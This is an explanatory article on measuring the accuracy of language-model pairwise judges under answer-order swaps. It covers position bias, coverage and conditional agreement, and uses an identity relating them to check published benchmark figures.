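# Judge accuracy on order-stable verdicts and on all comparisons

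## Pairwise judging and the effect of answer order

A pairwise judge is a language model that reads a prompt and two responses, then reports which response is better. AI developers use such judges to rank model outputs, help train other models and fill public leaderboards, as Yagubyan notes in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026). Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) explain the reasons for the method in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. People ask chat assistants for travel blog posts and explanations of monetary policy, which have no single correct answer that a simple program could look up. Older automatic measures, which count the words a response shares with a reference answer, work badly on such requests. Human readers can judge the responses, but they are slow and expensive. So Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to read the question and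 both answers and pick the better one.

Because the judge stands in for people, researchers collect human verdicts on a sample of comparisons, each with one prompt and two responses, and count how often the judge picks the same response. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) describes this check as standard practice for benchmarks that score long research reports. The verdict that counts as right is called the reference label. It can be a human preference or a label for objective correctness, as in JudgeBench, a set of test items in mathematics, coding and other subjects. The agreement figure matters beyond the sample because a team that trusts it will go on to use the judge on thousands of comparisons that nobody has labelled.

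Pairwise judging commonly uses one of two response formats, which Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) distinguish in *Judging the Judges*. In the two-option mode, the judge must name one response as better. In the three-option mode, it may also declare a tie. The two-option mode is a forced choice, a term that *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) uses more broadly for any task in which the rater selects exactly one option. The paper notes that when two options are both reasonable and no option covers that case, a single selection doesn't show that both were reasonable.

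A verdict alone doesn't show how large the difference between two responses was. Yagubyan had two OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of strong responses, fifty times each, and also score every response separately on a ten-point scale. The average gap between the two scores in a pair was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, yet both judges regularly named winners in the pairwise task.

### One comparison in both orders

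The judge receives both responses in a single text, so one has to come first. Position bias is the tendency to favour a response because of its place in that text. Zheng and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4 compared an answer from GPT-3.5 with one from Vicuna-13B, a smaller open model. GPT-4 rated the GPT-3.5 answer more detailed and better when it came first, but preferred the Vicuna answer when the order was swapped. The researchers note that human decisions show position bias too. They suspect that in language models it comes from the training data or from the left-to-right way these models process text.

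An evaluator can detect the effect with a swap test, which sends the comparison to the judge twice, once in each order, and checks whether the same response wins both times. Shi and colleagues illustrate it with the question "Compute 1+...+100". One response is just "5050", and the other writes out the summation formula and reaches the same answer. In their example, when the short answer comes first, the judge picks the worked answer, with the justification that it uses the formula and includes more detail. When the worked answer comes first, the judge picks the short one, with the justification that it is more concise. Each justification sounds reasonable by itself, so a reader who saw only one run would have no reason to suspect that the order mattered.

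The judge returned "B" both times but chose a different response each time, because "B" means "the response in second place" and a different response was second in each run. An evaluator has to convert each letter to the response it refers to before comparing the runs. *Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) likewise defines a position flip as a change in which response wins.

Suppose that the reference label favours the worked answer. Under forced choice the two runs can then combine in four ways:

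| Short answer shown first | Worked answer shown first | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Picks worked answer | Picks worked answer | Order-stable and right |
| Picks short answer | Picks short answer | Order-stable and wrong |
| Picks worked answer (second place) | Picks short answer (second place) | Order-split |
| Picks short answer (first place) | Picks worked answer (first place) | Order-split |

An order-stable verdict can still be wrong. For example, a judge that consistently favors shorter responses would pick "5050" in both orders, which doesn't match the label. In an order-split verdict, the judge picks a different response in each order and only one matches the label, so it is right exactly once. As Shaik and colleagues point out, the accuracies of the two orders on split comparisons must therefore add up to one. A tie option adds further combinations, such as a tie in one order and a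 winner in the other.

The two kinds of split in the table differ in direction, which researchers often measure separately. One direction can be much more common than the other. On SummEval, a collection of text summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) counted 908 comparisons in which swapping the order changed the verdict of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The judge chose whichever summary came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in one; the rest fitted neither pattern. The direction can also change with the material being judged. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini on school reading passages and student essays. Among its order-split verdicts, the model favoured the first text 97% of the time on the passages and 3% of the time on the essays.

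A single number for position bias can miss most of the problem, because splits in opposite directions cancel out. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measures position bias as the distance between one half and the first position's share of wins over both orders. Suppose a forced-choice judge splits on 30 of 100 comparisons, picking a different answer when the order is swapped. If it favours the first position in all 30, that position gets 130 of the 200 wins, and the measured bias is 0.15. If it favours the first position in 15 and the second in 15, each position gets 100 wins and the measured bias is zero. In both cases, the order of the answers decided the outcome of 30 comparisons. The number of splits matters for accuracy on stable verdicts, regardless of their direction.

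### Swapping the order and repeating the prompt

A verdict can also change when the prompt stays the same. Language models usually generate text by sampling from a range of likely continuations, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Verdicts may vary even at temperature zero, where the model should always take the most likely continuation and give the same output each time. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) sent identical comparisons to four judges on Google's cloud platform ten times each at temperature zero, and some verdicts changed, at rates that differed greatly between judges. Ayyagari did not isolate the cause, but earlier work suggests rounding differences when a server processes many requests together, the way some models route a request through different parts of the network, and changes of hardware.

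This noise can look like position bias. Suppose a judge picks the same response nine times out of ten in either order, and each run is independent. Order has no effect on this judge, but its two verdicts in a swap test will still disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), as often as if it had received the same prompt twice. A split after one swap therefore shows that the verdict is unstable, but only repeated runs in a fixed order can show how much of the instability comes from the order. The illustration from Shi and colleagues also shows this noise, since their judge switches to the short answer when it receives the original prompt again.

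Shaik and colleagues separated the effect of answer order from random variation between runs. They gave 100 comparisons to four small open-weight judges, which they ran on their own hardware with sampling switched off. Repeating the original order changed no verdicts, while swapping the order changed between 19 and 47 of each judge's 100 verdicts, so the changes in that setting came from the order. The result may not hold for a judge behind a commercial service, where the same prompt may get two different answers.

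Shi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for commercial models, on somewhat looser evidence. They sent each of several hundred prompts three times at temperature 1 and recorded the share of trials that gave the most frequent verdict. The most capable judges averaged over 0.95, and they concluded that position bias is not just random variation. That is probably right, but 0.95 is less impressive than it looks, because with three trials and two options the share can't fall below two thirds. An average of 0.95 means that for about 15 prompts in 100, one verdict differed from the other two.

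Some published flip rates combine the effects of chance and answer position. Yagubyan randomized the order of the responses in each of the fifty trials, so the reported average of 13.6% of trials departing from the majority verdict includes both. Repeatability also does not show that a judge is sound, since a judge that always picked the first response would repeat itself perfectly. Norman and colleagues found a less extreme case in Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba. It had the highest repeat agreement of the judges they tested for repeatability, at 0.992, and the largest position bias of all 21 judges in the study.

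### The human label as an imperfect reference

Everything so far has treated the reference label as correct, but when the label is a human preference, a second person would often have given a different one. Zheng and colleagues found that two human experts agreed on 81% of first-turn comparisons where both named a winner, and on 63% when ties were included. Later studies on harder material found less agreement. Hwang and colleagues paid experts to rank research reports, with ties allowed, and found 55% agreement. In the MultiPref dataset, two crowdworkers and two screened experts labelled each of about 10,000 comparisons. Jha (2026) reports in *Whose Gold?* that the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of them.

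Carelessness explains only part of the disagreement between annotators. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) traces most of the disagreements it examines in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, a similar dataset, to personal taste or to prompts that leave room for interpretation. One prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response lists considerations in 356 words, while the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. Readers differ over which they prefer, and more careful annotation would not change that. If a benchmark stores one winner for that prompt, it records someone's preference, so a judge that picks the other response has not obviously made an error.

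Jha looked at the 2,885 MultiPref items on which the crowdworkers agreed with each other and the experts agreed with each other. The two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these items, so a judge's measured agreement with humans depends partly on which annotators were used.

Disagreement should be worst when the two responses are close in quality. Brocai and Becker explain why with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning pairwise verdicts into a ranking. The model gives each response *i* a strength θᵢ and sets the probability that a rater prefers *i* to *j* at

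P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ)).

If the strengths differ by 3, a rater prefers the stronger response about 95% of the time, and two independent raters agree on about 91% of such comparisons. If they differ by 0.2, a rater prefers the stronger response only 55% of the time, and two raters agree barely more often than chance. A judge that always picked the stronger response would therefore match one person's label on 95% of comparisons with a gap of 3 and 55% of those with a gap of 0.2, which is the highest accuracy any judge can expect.

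Hwang and colleagues found that experts agreed much more with each other and with the judge when the comparison included only three systems of clearly different quality. *ReFigBench* (2026), a benchmark for redrawing scientific figures as editable slides, compared a judge's scores with human preferences. The judge's preference matched the human one 46.7% of the time when its scores for the two versions differed by less than two points, and 87.0% of the time when they differed by more than ten. The gap comes from the judge's own scores, so this result is stronger evidence that a larger gap predicts agreement with people than that people were unsure about close pairs.

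Jha's data conflict with this. Expert and crowd labels differed on 48% to 51% of items, whether the two models behind the responses were closely matched or far apart. Two things weaken the conflict. Jha sorted the items by the models' overall quality, and a strong model and a weak one can still give nearly equal answers to an easy question. The two groups of labelers may also want different things from a response, however large the gap between the models. Still, the data are a reason not to assume that labels become trustworthy as soon as one model is clearly better than the other.

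Shi and colleagues report that close comparisons are also the ones on which judges split most. Excluding order-split verdicts therefore probably excludes many comparisons with doubtful human labels too. This can be seen as removing either noise or the hard questions from the test.

Suppose a forced-choice judge matches the reference label on 86% of its order-stable verdicts and on 75% of all its verdicts, counting both orders. Both figures are correct and come from the same judge, comparisons and labels, but the first excludes comparisons where the judge's choice changed with the answer order.

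## Five accuracy figures from the same set of verdicts

The following record produces those two percentages. An evaluator gives a forced-choice judge 100 comparisons, each in both orders. It picks the right response in both orders on 60 comparisons and the wrong response in both orders on 10, and it splits on the other 30. Write R for the 60, W for the 10, S for the 30 and N for the 100. Five figures follow from these 200 verdicts:

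| Figure | Formula | Denominator | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-order accuracy | (R + S₁) / N | All comparisons, one verdict each | 60% to 90% | How often is the judge right in this particular order? |
| Order-averaged accuracy (A) | (2R + S) / 2N | All verdicts, two per comparison | 75% | How often is a single verdict right if the order is random? |
| Both-orders accuracy | R / N | All comparisons | 60% | How often does the judge find the right response whichever comes first? |
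| Coverage (c) | (R + W) / N | All comparisons | 70% | How often does the judge's choice survive the swap? |
| Conditional agreement (a) | R / (R + W) | Order-stable comparisons only | 85.7% | When the choice survives the swap, how often is it right? |

S₁ is the number of split comparisons on which the order used gives the right verdict. It can be anywhere from 0 to 30, so the first row has a range.

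Both-orders accuracy and conditional agreement have the same numerator, the 60 comparisons that the judge got right in both orders. Both-orders accuracy divides it by all 100 comparisons, and conditional agreement divides it by the 70 with stable verdicts. The evaluator sets the 100 by choosing the test set, but the 70 depends on the judge, and another judge might give stable verdicts on 50 of the same comparisons, or on 95. Coverage is the only one of the five figures that needs no reference labels, so an evaluator can also measure it on unlabelled comparisons.

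An evaluator can calculate order-averaged accuracy in several ways. One is to count the right verdicts, 150 out of 200, and another is to take the mean of the two single-order accuracies. A third is to give one point for each comparison that is right in both orders and half a point for each split, which also gives (60 + 15) / 100 = 75%. The half point is exact because every split contains one right verdict and one wrong one. Settling each split with a coin toss would give the same result on average. A study that counts splits as ties worth half a point is therefore reporting order-averaged accuracy, even if it calls the figure something else, although ties in the human labels need further rules.

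Which figure is useful depends on how the verdicts will be used. A team that runs the judge once per comparison, in a random order, should expect 75% of its verdicts to be right. A team that runs both orders, and sends a comparison to a person when the two verdicts differ, should expect the verdicts to agree on 70% of comparisons and to be right in 85.7% of those.

### How the chosen order changes single-order accuracy

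The counts in the example don't determine single-order accuracy. Suppose the judge picks the first response on every split, and the better response comes first in 20 of the 30 splits. The judge is then right on 60 + 20 comparisons and scores 80%. If the evaluator reverses the order of every comparison, the better response comes first in only 10 of the splits, and the same judge scores 70%. If the better response originally comes first in all 30, the two scores are 90% and 60%.

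RewardBench, a set of 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected response, always stores the preferred response first, so a judge that always picked the first response would score 100% on the set in its original order. Norman and colleagues point out this ordering and avoided the problem by randomizing the position of the preferred response for each item.

Randomizing the order makes single-order accuracy equal to order-averaged accuracy on average, but any one draw can give a higher or lower score. With 30 splits in 100 comparisons, the draw alone gives the score a standard deviation of about 2.7 points (√30 / 2). With 900 splits in 3,000 comparisons, the standard deviation is only half a point. Using a single random order to save judge calls is therefore reasonable on a large benchmark but a poor choice on a small one.

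*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a Meta study on training judges by reinforcement learning, reports accuracy separately for each order. On JudgeBench, the small open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 67.4% in one order and 42.3% in the other. EvalPlanner-Llama-8B, a judge trained to plan its evaluations, scored 38.2% and 62.8%. An evaluator who used only one order would have found Llama 29 points ahead with the first or more than 20 points behind with the second. Averaged over both orders, Llama scored 54.9% and EvalPlanner 50.5%, so the order accounted for most of the gap in each case.

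A judge can score about the same in both orders and still change many of its verdicts. On PPE Correctness, a much larger set of about 12,700 pairs, the same Llama model scored 54.7% and 54.1%, yet it changed its choice on 44.1% of pairs. It was right in one order on about half of these split pairs and in the other order on the rest. Shaik and colleagues found a similar balance in their four small judges, whose first-order verdicts were right on 47% to 51% of split pairs. Those verdicts were right on 60% to 69% of stable pairs, which is also the judges' conditional agreement because a stable verdict is the same in both orders.

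### Both-orders accuracy in JudgeBench and later studies

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) contains 350 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect response. GPT-4o wrote both responses in each pair, so that a judge could not rely on differences in style between models. *JudgeBench* gives each judge a swap test and combines the two verdicts. If the judge prefers the same response twice, or prefers it once and declares a tie once, that response becomes its decision. Choosing a different response each time counts as an error, and so does declaring two ties. Under forced choice, the score is both-orders accuracy.

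Tan and colleagues count conflicts as errors because a conflict shows that the judge is "either guessing or unable to reliably distinguish between responses". This is easier to defend here than on preference data, because one response in every pair is objectively wrong, so a conflict can't be explained by two equally good answers. But the rule gives a conflict zero, the same score as a wrong verdict in both orders. Suppose a second judge gets 60 of the 100 comparisons right in both orders and the other 40 wrong in both. It also scores 60%, although only 120 of its 200 verdicts are right, compared with 150 for the judge in the example.

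Later work often calls this figure "consistent accuracy". Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, describe testing both orders as standard practice and define the figure as

Acc = (1/|P|) Σ 1[V̂(x) = V*(x) and V̂(x̄) = V*(x̄)],

where the sum runs over the comparisons x in the test set P. Here x̄ is the same comparison with the responses swapped, V̂ is the judge's verdict and V* is the correct one. The bracket counts 1 if both verdicts are correct and 0 otherwise, so the formula reduces to R / N.

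Singh and colleagues use it to study whether a judge trained on responses from older, weaker models can still assess those from newer, stronger ones. They subtract the judge's consistent accuracy on the older responses from its consistent accuracy on the newer ones, and the result is negative for every model and training method they tried. This is good evidence that the judges were right in both orders less often on the newer responses. The difference doesn't show whether a judge became confidently wrong or more sensitive to order, because both changes lower R.

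Studies can also score the same benchmark by different rules. Norman and colleagues scored JudgeBench from one judgment per item and obtained 66.7% for GPT-4o. Tan and colleagues had obtained 50.9% with a simple prompt and 56.6% with a more elaborate one. The prompts differ between the two studies, so the scoring rule may not explain the whole gap, but it does tend to make Norman and colleagues' figure higher. Because the scoring rules differ, the 96.4% that Norman and colleagues report for Gemini 3.1 Pro also can't be compared directly with the 80.9% that Tan and colleagues report for o3-mini, the best model in their table.

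Whitehouse and colleagues follow each benchmark's custom, so their results table mixes two scoring rules. It reports accuracy in a single random order for RewardBench and both-orders accuracy for JudgeBench. Their larger judge, J1-Llama-70B, scores 93.3% on RewardBench and 60.0% on JudgeBench. Its accuracies on JudgeBench in the two orders were 68.9% and 72.6%, which average 70.8%, so about a third of the 33-point gap between the benchmarks comes from the stricter rule. The judge changed its choice on 20.6% of the JudgeBench pairs when the order was swapped, which gives a coverage of about 79%. Dividing the 60.0% by that coverage gives a conditional agreement of about 76%.

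### What uninformed judges score

A percentage is hard to read without knowing what a judge with no idea of quality would get. There is more than one way to have no idea, however. One judge could flip a fresh coin for every verdict. Another could always pick the first response. A third could follow a rule about the content that has nothing to do with quality, such as choosing the response whose first letter comes earlier in the alphabet. Under forced choice, their expected scores are:

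| Judge | Single-order | Order-averaged | Both-orders | Coverage | Conditional agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh coin flip each time | 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Always the first response | 0% to 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% | Undefined |
| Unrelated content rule | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% | 50% |

The coin-flipping judge is right half the time in each order, so it is right in both orders a quarter of the time. The judge that always picks the first response splits on every comparison, so it has no stable verdicts and its conditional agreement is undefined (zero divided by zero). Its single-order accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the better response comes first. The alphabetical judge never splits, because swapping the responses doesn't change their first letters.

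All three judges are equally uninformative, with an order-averaged accuracy of 50%. Their both-orders accuracy ranges from 0% to 50%, so that measure has no single chance level. Tan and colleagues describe GPT-4o's 50.9% as no better than random guessing, and they place most of the judges trained specially for the task below the random baseline. Their 50% baseline fits the alphabetical judge and the reward models they tested, which score each response separately, so order can't affect their verdicts.

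A pairwise judge that guesses independently each time would be right in both orders on 25% of comparisons. GPT-4o scored twice that, and its result would match an uninformed judge's only if nearly all its remaining verdicts were wrong in both orders. JudgeLM-7B, one of the specially trained judges, scored 25.1%, about the same as guessing. But the both-orders score alone can't distinguish a judge that guesses from one that is better than chance and easily swayed by order. For example, a forced-choice judge that is right in both orders on 25 of 100 comparisons, wrong in both on 5 and split on 70 also scores 25%, yet its order-averaged accuracy is 60% and its conditional agreement is 83%.

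The choice of accuracy figure also affects comparisons between pairwise judges and models that score one response at a time. Whitehouse and colleagues trained both kinds and concluded that the separate scorer did better under the stricter figure. For their larger models on PPE Correctness, it was right on 65.0% of pairs, while the pairwise judge was right in both orders on 61.2%. But the separate scorer also scored both responses equally on 13.7% of pairs. With half a point for each of those ties, it reaches 71.9%, compared with 72.6% for the pairwise judge when its accuracy is averaged over both orders. This removes the separate scorer's lead of almost four points, and neither kind of judge is clearly better on the averaged figure.

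### Studies that report coverage alongside accuracy

Some studies avoid the problem by separately reporting how often the verdict stays the same after the swap. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023) gives the average accuracy over both orders and a "positional agreement rate", which is coverage. With GPT-4 as the judge, the most accurate prompt reached 85.4% accuracy and 89.8% coverage. A prompt that had the model reconcile its conflicting verdicts raised coverage to 97.5%, but its accuracy was 83.0%. On the easier part of the test set, that second prompt gave 100% coverage and 94.0% accuracy. Because there were no splits, all the accuracy figures are equal there, and the judge was wrong in both orders on the remaining 6%.

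*LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also reports accuracy against human labels separately from "swap error", the share of comparisons in which a judge's verdict on the two answers changes when their order is swapped. Eight leading models judged which of two placements of an advertisement in a chatbot's answer people would prefer. Even the most stable models had a swap error of roughly one quarter. The judges could declare ties, so swap error includes changes between a tie and a winner and isn't exactly the share of splits as defined under forced choice.

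*Rehearse* (Ji and Ding, 2026) reports conditional agreement as its main figure, under the name "selective accuracy". Ji and Ding study automated systems that improve machine-learning code by trial and error, and use a judge to decide which proposed change deserves an expensive training run. Their main test has 296 pairs of changes. In each pair, only one change improved the result. The judge sees each pair in both orders and gives a verdict only if its two choices agree. Averaged over three judge models, 79.5% of those verdicts were right.

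The figure suits that use because the system ranks several proposals by votes, and a split gives neither proposal a vote. A split therefore does less harm than a vote for the wrong change. Ji and Ding take their terms from selective prediction, the study of classifiers that may decline to answer, and also report coverage.

*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) tests judges that compare search results for relevance. It treats order-split verdicts as ties and reports both accuracy and "accuracy (no ties)", which is conditional agreement. Conditional agreement was above 85% for every model and reached 93% for one, and the paper concludes that the judges are accurate when they express a decisive preference. That fairly describes the stable verdicts, but between about 24% and more than 45% of the pairs ended in a tie. A judge that splits on 45 of 100 pairs and is right on 93% of the other 55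 finds the right result in both orders for only about 51 of the 100.

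## How coverage and overall accuracy determine conditional agreement

Under forced choice, a judge's order-averaged accuracy and coverage determine its conditional agreement. Any two of these figures are usually enough to calculate the third. The equation relating them also shows how much of a high conditional agreement score comes from leaving comparisons out.

### Deriving the identity

We assume a judge sees every comparison in both orders. Its coverage is c, its conditional agreement is a and its order-averaged accuracy is A, all as fractions.

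Order-stable comparisons make up a share c of the set. The two verdicts on each one are either both right or both wrong, and they are right on a share a of these comparisons. Order-stable comparisons therefore contribute c·a to the order-averaged accuracy.

The order-split comparisons make up the remaining 1 − c. Each split contains one right verdict and one wrong one, so these comparisons contribute (1 − c)/2. Adding the two contributions gives

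A = c·a + (1 − c)/2.

Subtracting ½ from both sides leaves A − ½ = c·(a − ½), and dividing by c gives

a − ½ = (A − ½) / c.

So the judge's margin above 50% on stable verdicts is its overall margin divided by its coverage. The judge with 75% order-averaged accuracy and 70% coverage has an overall margin of 25 points. Dividing 25 by 0.7 gives 35.7 points, so its conditional agreement is 85.7%, which matches the counts.

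The counts also explain why the margin grows. That judge was right in both orders on 60 comparisons and wrong in both on 10, a difference of 50. The 30 splits contain equal numbers of right and wrong verdicts, so removing them keeps the difference at 50 but reduces the number of comparisons from 100 to 70.

The derivation is the same whether the judge splits because of position bias, random variation between runs or two nearly equal responses. The labels don't have to be correct either, because even a label that records one person's taste matches exactly one of the two responses.

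### How far the two figures can differ

The table gives the conditional agreement for several combinations of accuracy and coverage. A dash marks a combination that can't occur.

| Order-averaged accuracy | c = 100% | c = 80% | c = 60% | c = 40% | c = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 100% | – | – | – |
| 75% | 75% | 81.3% | 91.7% | – | – |
| 60% | 60% | 62.5% | 66.7% | 75% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
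| 40% | 40% | 37.5% | 33.3% | 25% | 0% |

If a judge is better than chance and splits at least once, its conditional agreement is higher than its order-averaged accuracy. If its order-averaged accuracy is exactly 50%, its conditional agreement is also 50% at any coverage above zero. Below 50%, splits make conditional agreement lower than order-averaged accuracy. For example, with an order-averaged accuracy of 40% and a coverage of 50%, the margin relative to chance doubles from −10 points to −20, so the conditional agreement is 30%.

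Real judges can fall below 50% when the test material is misleading. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* includes a set of 134 pairs in which the worse response answers a similar but different instruction, often in more polished prose. The researchers also discarded candidate pairs that ChatGPT-based judges mostly got right. With a plain prompt, ChatGPT had 17.9% order-averaged accuracy and 73.1% coverage on this set. The identity gives a conditional agreement of 6.1%, or 6 right verdicts on 98 stable pairs. Keeping only the stable verdicts lowered the score because the judge consistently chose the polished response.

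The dashes in the table come from a limit on coverage. Conditional agreement can't exceed 100% or fall below 0%, so its distance from one half is at most one half. Putting that into the identity gives

c ≥ |2A − 1|.

A judge that is right on 75% of all verdicts must therefore be stable on at least half the comparisons, and one that is right on 90% must be stable on at least 80%. Dropping splits can raise accuracy only slightly for very accurate judges. It raises accuracy most for mediocre judges with low coverage.

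On the same study's 100 pairs from ordinary preference datasets, the open model Falcon-180B-Chat had an order-averaged accuracy of 57.0% and a coverage of only 14.0% when the prompt asked for reasoning first. That is the lowest coverage possible at that accuracy, so all 14 stable verdicts were right and its conditional agreement was 100%. GPT-4 with the same kind of prompt had an order-averaged accuracy of 94.5% and a coverage of 91.0%. It was right in both orders on 90 pairs and wrong in both on one, so its conditional agreement was 98.9%. Falcon would rank first on conditional agreement alone, although it changed its choice on 86 of the 100 pairs.

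Getting all 14 stable verdicts right is also only weak evidence that the judge makes no errors on such verdicts, because a judge with a true error rate of 19% on them would get 14 in a row right about one time in twenty.

### Three judges with the same knowledge

A thought experiment separates what a judge knows from how it guesses. Three judges each see 200 comparisons in both orders. Each knows the right answer on the same 100 and always gives it, whatever the order. On the other 100, they have no idea which response is better, so they guess:

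- The slot-guesser always picks the response in first place.
- The coin-flipper makes a fresh random choice each time.
- The rule-follower picks the response whose first letter comes earlier in the alphabet.

Their expected results are:

| Judge | Right in both orders | Wrong in both orders | Split | Order-averaged accuracy | Coverage | Conditional agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot-guesser | 100 | 0 | 100 | 75% | 50% | 100% |
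| Coin-flipper | 125 | 25 | 50 | 75% | 75% | 83.3% |
| Rule-follower | 150 | 50 | 0 | 75% | 100% | 75% |

If a judge guesses by always picking the same slot, its verdict changes when the order is swapped, so conditional agreement excludes all its guesses. If it guesses at random in each order, its two verdicts match on half of the guessed comparisons, and half of those matching verdicts are wrong. If it guesses by a fixed rule that ignores order, its verdicts always match, so conditional agreement includes all its guesses.

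Conditional agreement ranges from 75% to 100% although the judges all know the same amount, so it would mislead a researcher who wants to know which model understands the material best. Both-orders accuracy, the stricter scoring that Tan and colleagues use, would mislead in the opposite direction. It equals A − (1 − c)/2, so at the same order-averaged accuracy each additional split lowers it. In this example, the slot-guesser scores 50%, the coin-flipper 62.5%, and the rule-follower, whose guessing the swap can't detect, 75%.

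For some users, however, the slot-guesser is the most useful of the three judges. The swap test identifies its 100 guesses without reference labels. A team that can leave those comparisons undecided, or pay people to look at them, is left with 100 verdicts, all correct. With the rule-follower, the team gets 200 verdicts, 50 of them wrong, and no indication of which. If the team needs a verdict on every comparison and has nobody to consult, the slot-guesser has no advantage. The team would have to settle the slot-guesser's splits by coin toss, and would get 150 correct verdicts on average from any of the three judges.

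Real judges have habits like the rule-follower's, such as a preference for longer or more elaborate answers. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows why the strength of such a preference can't be estimated from pairwise verdicts alone. Its model treats a response's apparent quality as its true quality plus a bonus for some visible feature. The verdicts depend only on the total, so a good plain response and a weaker elaborate one can look the same. On 48 sets of real verdicts, every assumed size of the bonus fitted the data equally well, and using 26 times as many comparisons did not help distinguish them. The size of a position effect, however, can be estimated from the verdicts. Conditional agreement therefore excludes many guesses driven by position but keeps those that follow the content.

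### A test on product searches

In January 2025 a search engineer published results that can be used to check the identity. The data came from WANDS, a public collection of furniture searches from the retailer Wayfair, in which people had rated how relevant each product was to each query. The judge was Qwen 2.5, an open model from Alibaba that can run on a laptop. It saw a query such as "entrance table" and two products, and had to choose the more relevant one. The correct answer was the product with the higher human rating.

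Given only the product names, shown in one order, the model was right on 75.08% of 1,000 pairs. The engineer then swapped the order and kept only the verdicts where the same product won both times. That left 65.8% of the pairs, and the model was right on 87.99% of those.

The accuracy on the dropped pairs follows by subtraction. The model was right on about 751 pairs in the original order, including 579 of the 658 stable pairs. It was therefore right on about 172 of the 342 pairs that the swap removed, or 50%, which is no better than chance.

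The engineer repeated the test with other product information, using the same model each time. The predicted figure in the next table is calculated from the identity, using accuracy in one order in place of order-averaged accuracy.

| Information shown | Accuracy in one order | Coverage | Conditional agreement, predicted | Conditional agreement, observed | Original-order accuracy on dropped pairs |
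|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 75.1% | 65.8% | 88.1% | 88.0% | 50% |
| Class | 70.5% | 58.0% | 85.3% | 87.8% | 47% |
| Category hierarchy | 74.6% | 69.7% | 85.3% | 86.1% | 48% |
| Description | 70.3% | 72.6% | 78.0% | 76.6% | 53% |
| All four | 78.1% | 65.2% | 93.1% | 91.7% | 53% |

With descriptions, the model made no choice on 13 pairs, which the last column leaves out. The predictions are within 2.5 points of the observed figures, but don't match exactly because accuracy in one order can differ from the average over both. Each share in the last column is based on only 260 to 420 pairs, so chance could explain the differences from 50%. Shaik and colleagues found a similarly even split on JudgeBench.

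In the table, category hierarchy has higher accuracy than product class on all pairs (74.6% against 70.5%) but lower accuracy on stable pairs (86.1% against 87.8%). A product's class is a short label such as "Kids Beds", while its category hierarchy gives a full path from a broad heading down to a specific type of chair or table.

That second difference is 1.7 points, with a standard error of about 1.9, so the data don't show that the class gives more accurate stable verdicts. They do show that the hierarchy's overall lead can vanish on stable verdicts. The identity predicts 85.3% for both because the hierarchy's larger margin is divided by a larger coverage. The model was right in both orders on 600 pairs with the hierarchy and 509 with the class. Both are inputs to the same judge, so the reversal is relevant to choosing what to show a model, but not to choosing between models.

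A change of prompt can have the same effect. In the instruction-following study, ChatGPT judged the 100 ordinary pairs with two prompts. Both asked for reasoning, and the second also asked the model to reconcile conflicting verdicts. The second prompt raised coverage from 64% to 89% and order-averaged accuracy from 74.0% to 77.5%. Conditional agreement nevertheless fell from 87.5% to 80.9%, so choosing a prompt by that measure would favor the one with lower order-averaged accuracy. With the second prompt, the number of pairs ChatGPT got right in both orders rose from 56 to 72, and the number it got wrong in both rose from 8 to 17.

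### Checking published figures with the identity

When a study reports all three figures, readers can use the identity to quickly check how it calculated them. In *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) asked six open models which of two medical exam questions would be harder for examinees, and used real examinees' results to determine the right answer. The models compared 13,520 pairs of questions from the USMLE and 10,680 from the PANCE, both licensing exams, with each pair presented in both orders.

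Their table gives accuracy on consistent pairs, the share of consistent pairs, and accuracy on all pairs with half a point for each split. In all twelve rows, the identity reproduces the first figure from the other two to within rounding error (about 0.1 percentage points). This match is guaranteed because the derivation also gives each split half a point, so it confirms only that the figures are what their labels suggest.

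The gap between the two accuracies is small in this study. The best judge, Google's Gemma 4 31B, scored 63.9% on all USMLE pairs and 66.8% on the 82.6% that were stable. Excluding unstable pairs raised its accuracy only slightly because coverage was high and its overall accuracy was only 14 points above 50%. One pair of judges still changed places. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano was ahead of Google's MedGemma on stable pairs, at 60.3% against 59.9%, but behind on all pairs, at 57.3% against 57.7%. These 0.4-point differences could easily be due to chance, especially since each exam question appeared in about 40 comparisons.

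The check is more informative when the figures don't fit. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 judges' verdicts with software developers' choices. On chat-based coding questions, Atla Selene 1, a model trained specially for judging, had a conditional agreement of 67.4% and an overall accuracy of 24.4%. Under forced choice, conditional agreement and order-averaged accuracy are always on the same side of 50%, so the 24.4% must be some other figure. It is probably both-orders accuracy, with unusable outputs also counted as errors.

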